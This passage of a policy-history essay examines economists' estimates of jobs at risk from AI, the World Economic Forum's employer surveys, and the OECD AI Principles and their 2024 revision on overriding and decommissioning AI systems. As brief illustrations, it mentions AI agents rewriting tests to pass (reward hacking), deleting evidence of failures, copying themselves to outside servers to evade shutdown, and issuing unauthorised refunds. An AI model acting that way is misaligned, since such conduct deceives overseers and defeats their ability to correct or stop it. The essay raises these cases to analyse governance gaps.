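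The difference between the two methods is easiest to see with bookkeepers. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of computerisation. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of American bookkeeping clerks did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. (That 24 percent describes how bookkeepers work and is not a risk score.) Suppose that 100 bookkeepers fall into three groups, with invented scores for the task method:

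| Bookkeepers | What they mostly do | Score by occupation | Score by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Enter invoices alone | 98% | 85% |
| 45 | Keep records and answer colleagues' questions | 98% | 62% |
| 35 | Explain accounts to clients and train staff | 98% | 35% |

For the same 100 people doing the same work, a researcher using the occupational method counts all of them as being at high risk, and a researcher using the task method counts 20. If software then improves slightly and the middle group's score rises from 62 to 72 percent, the second researcher's count jumps from 20 to 65.

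The OECD's 9 percent estimate is not independent of the 47 percent, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores. If Frey and Osborne misjudged what machines could do, the OECD figure contains the same mistake. The statistical method may also explain some of the drop. Predictions like these usually vary less than the scores they are based on, so fewer workers end up near either extreme. With a fixed cutoff at 70 percent, a moderate shift in scores can then greatly reduce the number of workers counted as at risk. Consistent with this, Arntz and colleagues found fewer workers at very low risk as well as fewer at very high risk.

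Arntz and colleagues' more useful contribution was probably their argument that even a correct estimate of jobs at risk would not show how many jobs would be lost. Firms adopt technology slowly. In one German survey they cited, only 4 percent of firms had begun or were about to begin projects under the government's plan for digital industry. Workers can switch to tasks that machines don't do. New technology also creates jobs for the people who make it, and creates others elsewhere by lowering prices and raising incomes. One study they cited found that computerisation had added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They concluded that large job losses were unlikely, and that governments should concentrate on inequality and on training for less qualified workers.

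### From jobs at risk to jobs exposed

The OECD returned to the question in March 2018. Its researchers again built on Frey and Osborne's work and used survey data on individual jobs, this time from 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). They put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability of automation of at least 70 percent, and gave a further 32 percent a probability between 50 and 70 percent, according to a press article reposted by the Center for Jobs. The same study could be cited for a reassuring 14 percent or, by adding the two groups, an alarming 46 percent, almost exactly Frey and Osborne's result for the United States. The OECD's annual *Employment Outlook* for 2023 put 27 percent of employment in the occupations at highest risk.

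The World Bank devoted its 2019 World Development Report, *The Changing Nature of Work*, to the subject. The report noted that the estimates varied widely and described fears of mass unemployment as exaggerated. It recommended spending on health and education, and social protection that did not depend on a formal job.

In 2024 the IMF's staff instead estimated exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job. *Gen-AI*, a presentation by Melina, who co-wrote the study, described its subject as the effect of AI on jobs in richer and poorer economies, including its potential to displace workers. The staff found that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide were exposed, and about 60 percent in advanced economies. These are the largest of the well-known figures but, read correctly, the least alarming, because they include people whom AI would help. A surgeon who uses AI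 to read scans counts as exposed, as does a telephone salesperson whose employer has bought a program that makes the calls, though only the salesperson has much reason to worry.

More recent IMF work suggests that even a perfect count of lost jobs would leave out much of what matters to workers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reported research on whether machines take over the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Satellite navigation removed the expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so more people could do the work and wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software removed a simpler task, which left fewer jobs but more demanding and better-paid work for those who kept them. A job count would show a gain in the first case and a loss in the second, but not the changes in pay.

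### The Forum asks employers

From the start, the Forum used a different method, asking large companies how they expected their own workforces to change over about five years. For the first edition, described in the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), it surveyed personnel chiefs and other senior executives at more than 350 companies. They expected a net loss of over 5 million jobs in 15 economies by 2020, with office and administrative workers losing the most. The announcement listed AI as one technology in the Fourth Industrial Revolution, alongside 3D printing and genetics. Respondents thought flexible working was the biggest driver of change, and Saadia Zahidi, who led the Forum's employment programme, stressed that the disruption would be about "much more than simply automation".

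Ten months later, the World Economic Forum's website ran a more reassuring article, *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), which presented the OECD's 9 percent estimate.

The later editions include the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) and the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). Their headline figures move around a great deal:

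| Edition | Basis | Forecast to | Jobs gained | Jobs lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over 350 companies, 15 economies | 2020 | 2.1 million | 7.1 million | −5 million |
| 2018 | Companies with over 15 million workers | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2023 | 803 companies, 45 economies | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | Employers' answers applied to 1.18 billion workers | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

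In these four editions (the table omits the one from 2020), the net figure alternates between a loss and a gain. Employers' expectations may have changed, but the Forum also changed the samples, the countries and the way it scaled up the answers. In 2018 the companies in the survey expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The Forum extended these trends to large firms around the world and estimated 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained, both about 76 times the survey figures. It advised readers to treat the estimates with caution.

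A bigger problem with the 2025 totals is that they mostly concern things other than AI. The Forum attributed 11 million of the new jobs (about 6 percent) and 9 million of the lost ones (about 10 percent) to AI and information processing. Farm work had the largest expected growth, with 35 million more workers by 2030, mainly because of the shift to a greener economy. Quoting "78 million new jobs" as a forecast about AI is misleading, because the number mostly reflects farming, ageing populations and internet access.

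### How the early forecasts have fared

Employers have repeatedly expected automation to arrive faster than it did. In 2018 they told the Forum that machines accounted for 29 percent of the hours spent on work tasks, and they expected 42 percent by 2022. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47 percent of tasks by 2025. In 2023 they put the share at 34 percent, one point higher than in 2020, and expected it to reach 42 percent by 2027, five years later than they had forecast in 2018. The Forum deserves credit for publishing this comparison prominently.

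The 2025 edition doesn't show whether the forecast of 47 percent came true, because the Forum had changed the question. Employers said that people did 47 percent of tasks mostly on their own, that technology did 22 percent, and that the two did 30 percent together. Counting half of the shared tasks as machine work puts the machines' share at 37 percent, well below the forecast, while counting all of them puts it at 52 percent. These figures are executives' impressions, since companies don't measure how long their machines spend on "reasoning and decision-making".

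Mass unemployment has not arrived either. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) puts global unemployment at 5 percent in 2025 and labour productivity growth at 1.5 percent a year since 2020. Neither number is a sign that machines have replaced workers on a large scale. The figures support Arntz and colleagues' point that adoption lags far behind capability, but they don't refute Frey and Osborne, who wrote about what computers could do and whose "decade or two" runs until 2033.

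The forecasts about particular occupations have a mixed record. Frey and Osborne expected office clerks and most transport and logistics workers to be in the first wave of automation. Clerical jobs still top employers' lists of declining work, but in 2025 employers expected delivery drivers to be among the occupations adding the most jobs. Frey and Osborne's largest mistake was probably about creative work, which they thought would be safe for decades. In 2025, graphic designers appeared just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs for the first time, two years after employers had expected moderate growth, and the Forum suggested generative AI as a reason. Frey and Osborne did foresee that algorithms would learn to write programs from a person's specification, although their model put most computing jobs in the low-risk group.

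### AI as something firms buy

Behind Frey and Osborne's estimates is a simple equation for what an economy produces:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is output, L_S is work that computers could do, C is computer capital, L_NS is work that computers can't do, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each kind of work matters. Because the equation adds L_S and C, a unit of computing exactly replaces a unit of human work that computers could do. As the price of computing falls over time, firms buy more of it and workers move into tasks that computers can't do.

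Economists have used equations like this because they are an effective way to think about wages. But C, the computer capital, has only a quantity and a price. In the equation, a firm that buys more of it gets more of the work it wanted done. An AI agent that deletes the evidence of a failed test, or copies itself to another company's servers, could appear only as computer capital that is somewhat less productive than the firm had hoped.

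Suppose that an insurer replaces ten clerks with an AI agent and saves $500,000 a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the agent, in pursuit of its target, does $100 million of damage to other firms. The expected damage is $1 million a year, twice the saving, and others bear it. The count of jobs at risk would be ten with or without this danger.

Frey and Osborne twice came close to the problem that worried Stuart Russell, which was that a machine would pursue its task ruthlessly even if the person who set the task had left something out. They listed it as an advantage of algorithms that a designer can make one "ruthlessly satisfy the small range of tasks it is given". They also argued that the main obstacle to automating creative work was that people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. They thought this difficulty protected jobs, because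 they assumed that nobody can automate a task without being able to specify it. Russell expected engineers to build the machine anyway, with a faulty specification. With generative AI, companies can now automate a good deal of creative work without anyone writing down what makes a drawing good.

### Korinek's scenarios

Some economists did model more extreme outcomes, one of them in the IMF's own magazine. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) starts from a disagreement over whether there is a limit to the complexity of what a human brain can do. If people can always learn more complex tasks, workers can keep moving to tasks that machines can't yet do, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, machines may eventually reach it, and workers will have no such tasks left to move to.

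Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, set out three scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers find better jobs. In the second, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do all human work, within 20 years. In the third, it does so in five years. He gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent. The economic results came from a model he developed with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster than before. Wages rise at first, while labour is still scarce, then collapse as machines become able to do everything.

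He advised governments to test their tax systems, welfare programmes and financial rules against all three scenarios. They could start with a small basic income, for example, and increase it if wages fell. He also advised them to track technical benchmarks, investment and adoption to see which scenario was unfolding. By October 2024, in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), his fastest scenario had AGI arriving in three to five years.

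This picture is far more radical than anything in the job counts, and the IMF was willing to publish it. But the machines in it still do what their owners want. Korinek argued that governments should be able to design institutions that compensate workers, because the same abundance of machines causes both the boom and the fall in wages. That argument holds if people remain in charge of the machines and the wealth they produce, which all three scenarios assume.

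The IMF later took up the approach. Barhoumi and colleagues described a workshop that the Fund held with Korinek's research initiative in December 2025, and they called AI a "macro-critical transition" rather than an ordinary technology shock. The participants compared two five-year paths, one with slow and uneven adoption and one with rapid automation across the economy. The discussion of growth and debt considers existential risk through its effect on interest rates. If investors expect either explosive growth or a greater chance of catastrophe, real interest rates may rise early, because people who expect to become very rich or to die have less reason to save. Higher rates would make government debt more expensive, which is a real concern for a heavily indebted government but a minor one compared with human extinction.

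### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a growth model around the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it before stopping for good.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. Jones started by assuming that a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. At first, a year of AI offers growth worth 10 percent of annual consumption against a 1 percent chance of losing six times annual consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent, so it makes sense to continue. But as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual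 consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If doubling your income always adds the same amount to your wellbeing, as is commonly assumed, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time people consume about 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Another common assumption is that consumption can only raise wellbeing up to a limit. In that case, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

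Economists disagree about which assumption is better, so the model doesn't settle what a government should do. It does show that the standard economic tools can handle the subject. They can also produce the surprising result that a rational society might accept a one-in-three risk of not surviving in order to get richer. The example doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen. It takes the 1 percent as given, so a regulator in the model can't lower it by requiring better tests or limiting what agents may do.

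### Were they right to concentrate on jobs?

The economic bodies had good reasons to focus mostly on employment. Governments already had data on what workers do and earn, whereas in 2016 there were hardly any capable AI agents to study. Employment also mattered politically, because most adults live on wages and vote. Studying automation was squarely within an employment directorate's responsibilities, while a paper on machines escaping human control might have been hard to justify.

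The concern has also been at least partly justified, and a government that had spent the previous decade improving adult education would have little reason to regret it. In the Forum's survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54 percent expected AI to displace many existing jobs, 24 percent expected it to create many new ones, and only 12 percent expected higher wages. The share of businesses using AI in at least one function rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 88 percent in the latest estimate.

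The difficulty of measuring other AI risks is a weaker reason for leaving them out than it seems. In 2016, two available estimates of the share of US jobs at risk differed by a factor of five, and officials still used them. Frey and Osborne had produced one by holding a workshop, labelling 70 occupations they felt sure about and extending the pattern to the rest. Experts could have rated types of AI system in much the same way, by how much access people gave them, how far they acted alone and how easily someone could reverse their actions. These ratings would have been largely speculative in 2013, but by 2023 they would have been no rougher than the job estimates.

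In January 2026 the Forum made AI agents central to its thinking about employment. In the two fastest scenarios in *Four Futures*, agents take over key business processes by 2030, and some workers supervise hundreds of "digital employees". In the more optimistic of the two, "looming AGI risks" weigh on the long-term outlook, but the scenario doesn't explain what they are. The Forum compared the four futures using eight indicators, including unemployment, consumer confidence, company profit margins and the share of businesses expanding their use of agents. None measured how often agents exceed their instructions or how reliably people can stop them. Lack of data can't fully explain the omission, because the Forum included workers' AI literacy as an indicator even though it had to enter "N/A", explaining that no standard global measure existed.

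## The OECD AI Principles of 2019 and their revision in 2024

While the OECD's employment directorate was estimating how many jobs machines might take over, its digital policy committee was drafting a text for governments to adopt. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) became the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Officials usually call its ten provisions the OECD AI Principles. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, so this one's value depends on what governments promised and what they then did.

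### A year of drafting

In May 2018 the committee decided to set up an expert group, which met in Paris in September and November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 countries then in the OECD signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

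The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister for science and communications technology, chaired it. Thirty-three members, including Min, represented governments or the European Commission, and many of them came from ministries and agencies responsible for industry, telecommunications or the digital economy. The others included staff from IBM and Microsoft, trade unionists, privacy campaigners, and researchers from MIT and Harvard. Russia had two seats and China had none.

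Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind took part in the group as invited experts. Both companies were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, so Clark and Harding could have explained why some researchers feared it. But nobody on the membership list came from a research centre on existential risk, such as the one in Cambridge. The list doesn't show what anyone argued in the meetings.

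TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, complained in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its account of the first meeting, that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training". It called for requirements to keep people in command of AI systems, compulsory testing, audits for bias and security risks, and a role for collective bargaining. The 2019 text meets some of these demands. It includes a "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards that organisations should build in and encourages "social dialogue" about changes at work, but it doesn't make any kind of test compulsory.

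### What governments agreed to do

The first five provisions are the "values-based principles". They mostly concern "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, such as developing or operating it. In the 2019 version they were:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should use AI to benefit humanity and the planet.
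2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly and not pose unreasonable safety risks.
5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems.

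The other five provisions are recommendations to governments, and they are much more economic:

| Recommendation | What governments should do | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Invest in research and open datasets, and encourage companies to do the same | Research on "challenging technical issues", which the text doesn't specify |
| Digital ecosystem | Improve access to data, computing and knowledge | Safe sharing of data |
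| Policy environment | Help systems move from the laboratory to the market, and review regulation | Trials in a controlled environment before wider use |
| Skills and labour | Train people and support displaced workers | Safety of workers |
| International co-operation | Share knowledge, develop technical standards and agree on metrics | Standards for trustworthy AI |

Four of the five recommendations to governments concern research, infrastructure, markets and skills. None of the five includes examining the most capable systems, requiring developers to report accidents or employing people who understand how such systems fail. Even the review of regulation has an economic purpose, "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Governments also promised to promote and implement the first five principles, including the one on safety. But while the text gives practical suggestions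 for research, markets and training, it does not explain what implementing the safety principle would involve.

The preamble helps to explain this, because it presents trust mainly as a condition for the adoption of AI and ends with the hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". In this view, a government wants safe AI partly because people won't buy or use AI they distrust. That argument is sensible for most products but weaker for a system whose failures would mostly hurt people other than its buyers, or one that seems trustworthy until it has enough access to do serious damage.

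Still, the Recommendation addresses more than economic growth. One of its principles covers human rights and democracy, and its preamble lists inequality, privacy and digital security among the challenges. These concerns do not include loss of control.

### The safety principle before and after

Under the 2019 safety principle, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. AI actors should keep track of data, processes and decisions so that people can later analyse a system's outputs. They should also systematically manage risks at every stage of the lifecycle, including bias and risks to privacy, security and safety.

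Much of this could also apply to a car or a toaster. It covers whether a product works properly under certain conditions, but not whether anyone can stop it if it doesn't. The coding agent that rewrites its tests would breach the principle because it isn't functioning appropriately, but the 2019 text has no provision for what should happen next. The accompanying definitions mention that a decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is operating, on the assumption that the decision is enough to shut it down.

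On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted a revised text that added a paragraph to the safety principle. The paragraph provides for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

If a shop's customer-service agent starts giving unauthorised refunds, an employee can override it by cancelling them, and a developer can repair it by finding and correcting the fault. If neither works, the shop can decommission the agent by switching it off and handing its work to staff. The word "safely" matters more in settings such as a hospital, which can't simply unplug the software that allocates its intensive-care beds, because patients would still need beds.

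The phrase "undesired behaviour" is broader than anything in the 2019 principle. It would include misalignment, because it covers a system that does something its developers or users don't want, even if nobody has misused the system and it hasn't broken down.

In a report for the ministers' meeting, the OECD (2024) proposed the new paragraph in response to discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". The report described this risk as a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain had held the previous November, and mentioned the summits due to follow in South Korea and France. But the text that ministers adopted does not mention loss of control by name. The notes to the Recommendation describe the paragraph's purpose as "addressing safety concerns", one of the revision's seven aims, which also included countering misinformation and protecting the environment.

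There is less sign that the adhering governments had been pressing for the change. The OECD sent out a questionnaire in December 2023, when 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation. It reported that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, but according to the note under its chart, only seven answered that question. Seventeen answered the equivalent question about opportunities, where productivity came first. Respondents rated the alignment of AI systems' objectives with human values as one of the more important policy priorities, behind governance, responsible use and people's safety. One respondent wanted more work on whether the principles could deal with frontier AI.

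Whether the new paragraph counts as agreed text on loss of control depends on how much one expects of such a text. Governments agreed that people should keep the ability to override, repair and decommission AI systems. This is almost the same as being able to direct, correct and stop them, which people can no longer do when they lose control. They agreed to this because of a debate about losing control, so it seems right to count the paragraph as the third step on the scale from mention to mechanism.

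The paragraph is thin, though, and gives nobody in particular the job of providing the mechanisms. The accountability principle requires "AI actors" to act, whereas this paragraph says only that mechanisms should "be in place". A government or company can use the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "as needed" to justify doing little. Nor does the text call for anyone to check that an off switch works on a system that might evade it. Even an excellent shutdown procedure may be useless if an agent has already copied itself to rented servers. In the terms that Stix and colleagues proposed, the paragraph deals reasonably well with "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, but offers little once a system is actively escaping control.

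The revised Recommendation does not mention AI agents by name either. The committee's next report on whether the text is still relevant is due by 2029, five years after the revision.

### A definition that travelled

The definition of an AI system is probably the most widely copied part of the Recommendation. Legislators who want to regulate AI have to specify what the law covers, and many would rather borrow a definition than negotiate one.

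In 2019 governments defined an AI system as a machine-based one that works towards "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment, and said that some such systems are more autonomous than others. The OECD Council revised the definition in November 2023. It now covers a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. Under the current definition, systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

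The OECD said it added "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI, and "adaptiveness" to cover systems that keep changing once in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. Autonomy had been in the definition from the start, but the OECD said the Council reworded that sentence because readers might have thought it described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls.

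For loss of control, the most interesting change is the removal of "human-defined". The OECD's reason was that people don't always program a system's objectives directly. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers, and some systems may be able to learn new objectives. Read literally, the 2019 definition assumed away the problem that Stuart Russell raised, because it covered only objectives that people had set. The OECD presented the edit as a matter of technical accuracy and drew no conclusion about safety from it.

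An AI agent fits both versions of the definition, since booking a flight or deleting a file is a decision that influences a virtual environment, but a spam filter fits them too. Under the definition, systems vary in their autonomy, but none of the ten provisions becomes stricter as autonomy increases.

The definition then spread quickly. According to the OECD, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the 2023 version. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its definition and its description of an AI system's life cycle. *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (Garcia, Tursman and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of definitions that starts with the OECD's and includes those in a 2020 US federal law and Colorado's AI Act. Its publisher, the American policy organisation Aspen Digital, concluded that existing and proposed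 laws almost always take their definition of AI from one of four such families.

This is good evidence that soft law can spread, and that part of a non-binding text can gain legal force when a legislature copies it. But the influence ran both ways. OECD countries revised the definition urgently, ahead of the full review, partly to align it with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. A definition is also easy to adopt because it imposes no obligations. The EU itself wrote the AI Act's bans on some uses of AI and its requirement that companies have high-risk systems assessed before sale. The adoption of the definition therefore doesn't show that the OECD's safety principle has changed how anyone builds AI.

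### Too general to constrain anyone?

In the 2024 review, some of the governments that had adopted the principles reported finding them hard to use, mainly because such high-level and wide-ranging statements were difficult to turn into practical measures. Several thought the principles insufficient without regulation. JD Supra's law-firm guide *AI Watch* notes that the Recommendation does not explicitly address compliance or oversight, so whether an AI company has to follow the principles depends on what each country does.

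European policy shows how little the OECD principles rule out. The EU has a binding law that prohibits some uses of AI and requires assessments. In 2023 Britain chose non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors. The OECD's review cites both approaches as implementing its principles, and the EU and Britain can each fairly claim to be doing so. Since the OECD principles are compatible with such different policies, they can't be what led either the EU or Britain to choose its own.

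The usual defence is that only a general text could have won such wide agreement. The OECD said it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Weapons treaties had taken decades, as Russell pointed out, but governments adopted the OECD principles one year after setting up an expert group. A month later, the G20 welcomed principles drawn from them. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU. A draft with licensing rules or legal limits on autonomy would almost certainly have taken longer and attracted fewer countries.

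This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the OECD to write a treaty, but it doesn't explain why the text makes practical suggestions on some subjects and not others. The 2019 text proposes data trusts for sharing information, trials in controlled environments and training throughout people's working lives. Governments could have added, in equally general and non-binding terms, that they should develop the expertise to evaluate the most capable AI systems, though this might have met resistance.

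### What governments did about it

The OECD has reviewed implementation several times. Its first review, in 2021, focused on the five recommendations to governments and drew on a database of more than 600 initiatives from over 60 countries. A second, based on reports up to May 2023, gave examples for all ten provisions. By the 2024 report, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024.

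Governments acted most visibly on investment. They had reported about 400 initiatives on the digital ecosystem, about 290 on research, more than 200 on skills, and over 300 on inclusive growth and well-being. These add up to more than the whole database, so an initiative can count under several headings. France put €445 million into its AI research programme between 2018 and 2022, and the EU allocated €1 billion a year to AI. The OECD's report gives no such count for the safety principle and no budget for safety research.

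Its examples of action on safety are mostly about ordinary uses of AI. Canada requires federal institutions to assess and publish the likely effects of automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. Six countries, including Germany and Japan, had passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. Türkiye was compiling an inventory of national data. These measures are reasonable, but none of them would help an official determine whether a frontier model could evade its operators. Britain's AI Safety Institute, the initiative most relevant to that question, appears in the report under international co-operation, as an outcome of the 2023 summit.

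The database is better evidence of what governments wanted to be seen doing than of what the principles caused. Governments report their own initiatives, and many of these policies would have existed without the OECD. A count of policies also gives a small website the same weight as a billion-euro programme, and the OECD noted that countries still rarely monitored or evaluated their AI strategies. Even so, governments that reported hundreds of research and data projects are very unlikely to have left out a comparable effort on safety.

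Even on employment, governments mostly chose the easier measures. The OECD found many training schemes and attempts to attract AI specialists, but few efforts to monitor AI's effects on the labour market or to help workers through the change, so the unions' complaint from 2018 still held.

More recent work has tried to make the principles practical. In June 2026, a contributor to the OECD's website announced an AI Policy Toolkit, writing that "the hardest part is rarely agreeing on principles" and that governments struggle more to find concrete examples to follow (OECD, 2026). The questions that shaped the toolkit included how to fill gaps in computing capacity and how to expand the use of AI in farming, schools and hospitals. The contributor also described the risks of advanced AI as a shared problem that requires international co-operation.

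The OECD (2026) published an index in February to measure countries' AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the Recommendation. It focuses on the five recommendations to governments rather than on the safety principle. A country could probably improve its score by building data centres and training engineers, even if nobody there had tested whether AI systems could be shut down.

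## How loss of control and AI agents entered the OECD's work, 2022 to 2026

The OECD linked its 2024 paragraph on overriding and decommissioning AI systems to the debate at Britain's AI Safety Summit, but its staff had discussed catastrophic risks from AI before the summit. They met experts to discuss these risks in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as part of a project with "existential" in its title.

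### A closed workshop in October 2022

The OECD's AI unit and Strategic Foresight Unit organised the meeting on 20 October. The Strategic Foresight Unit, part of the Secretary-General's office, studies possible futures. The two units' project was called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The meeting's rules allowed participants to repeat what they had heard but not to reveal who had said it, so the OECD's summary reports the group's views without attributing them to anyone.

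The summary lists 20 participants. Nine worked for the OECD, and none of the other 11 came from a ministry or trade union. Four of the 11 came from AI laboratories: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Clark had helped draft the OECD's AI Principles while working for OpenAI. Five came from organisations that study long-term and extreme risks or fund work on them, including the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other two were an engineering professor from Carnegie Mellon University and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research centre.

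The participating experts foresaw the development of AI agents. In 2022, language models mostly wrote text for a person to read. The experts expected an important milestone when developers combined such models with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the actions its developers want, and connected the result to the internet. The systems could then become "active" agents that edit and analyse documents for people and send them to the right recipients. Office workers now use AI agents for this kind of task. The experts added that such agents might produce results their users had not intended, and that nobody had a robust method of preventing this.

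They also argued that ordinary AI systems already showed small versions of the problems that worried researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their example was "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding agent rewrites its tests instead of fixing the software. If the problem is the same at both scales, governments can study it before the dangerous systems exist.

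The experts thought AI might replace highly paid workers such as programmers before low-paid ones. Nine years earlier, Frey and Osborne's model had put most computing jobs in the low-risk group.

According to the summary, participants agreed that AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that these deserved governments' attention. The experts expected many of the risks to grow steadily as systems became more capable and more widely used, so they wanted governments to act before the risks escalated. This agreement is weak evidence of expert opinion, because people who have chosen to work on extreme risks can be expected to agree that they matter. The OECD acknowledged in a note under the list of participants that the workshop was an initial discussion with experts focused on long-term risks, and said it would seek broader input later.

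The summary is also vague about how a catastrophe would happen. It lists seven developments that could lead to such risks: AI in weapons, mass persuasion, job displacement, unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, governments and companies using AI to weaken citizens' autonomy, overreliance on flawed systems, and the spread of poor AI-generated data online. None of the seven involves a system that resists correction, and the summary never uses the phrase "loss of control". Stuart Russell's box in the World Economic Forum's 2017 report was much clearer, explaining why a machine might protect its own power supply.

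The participants were more specific about power, warning that training large models cost so much that a few big companies would probably go on dominating the market. They wanted governments to make this a "critical focus area" because those companies could make important decisions without answering to anyone, and governments might then have to rush out policy after the models were in use. The meeting included staff from three of the leading laboratories, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders.

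### A larger group, and less agreement

The broader input came through the Expert Group on AI Futures, which first met on 13 July 2023. Russell, a computer scientist whose warnings had appeared in the Forum's 2015 and 2017 risk reports, became one of its three co-chairs, which gave him a formal role at an intergovernmental body. The other two were Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, who then led strategic foresight at the German labour ministry.

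Schönstein's post is a clue to how the work started. The German labour ministry supported an OECD programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which included part of the OECD's foresight work on AI. The OECD's concept note for the new group listed a report for the programme among the planned outputs. An employment programme therefore helped to establish work on extreme risks at the OECD, even if work on jobs also competed with it for staff and attention.

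The Expert Group had little formal authority. It gave informal advice to the OECD's staff and to the working party on AI governance, where government delegates direct the staff's work on AI. Even if the group's members agreed unanimously that AI agents needed a reliable off switch, the staff would still have to write this up, and governments would have to decide whether to act. Under the concept note, the group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. It held six official meetings in its first 16 months, about half as many as planned, and did other work between them.

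The OECD (2023) counted 54 members from at least 21 countries. As the OECD had promised, the first meeting broadened the discussion. It included people well known for their concern about existential risk, such as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies; Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights organisation Access Now; and officials from Britain, Japan, Israel and the European Commission.

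According to the concept note, there was "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce its risks well in advance. But at the first meeting, members disagreed about whether AGI was possible, whether it might threaten human existence, and how much time to spend on it compared with the effects of existing systems. Some also thought that governments tended to regulate too early because of hypothetical harms. The members agreed that the group should cover all these views without forcing a consensus. This made the group more representative than the 2022 workshop, but also less likely to give governments a clear warning.

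### How the group chose its priorities

To decide which risks mattered most, the OECD surveyed the group. The OECD's account of the second meeting, in September 2023, describes the method:

1. Staff collected possible future risks, benefits and solutions from research and earlier discussions. Members commented on the draft, which produced a list of 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.
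2. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance. They had to consider both how large the effects might be and how probable they were.
3. Members also scored each item from 0 to 10 for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.
4. Staff placed the items on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other, and calculated how much members disagreed about each.

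This survey was better than the Forum's because the OECD told its experts to weigh size and probability together and measured how much they disagreed.

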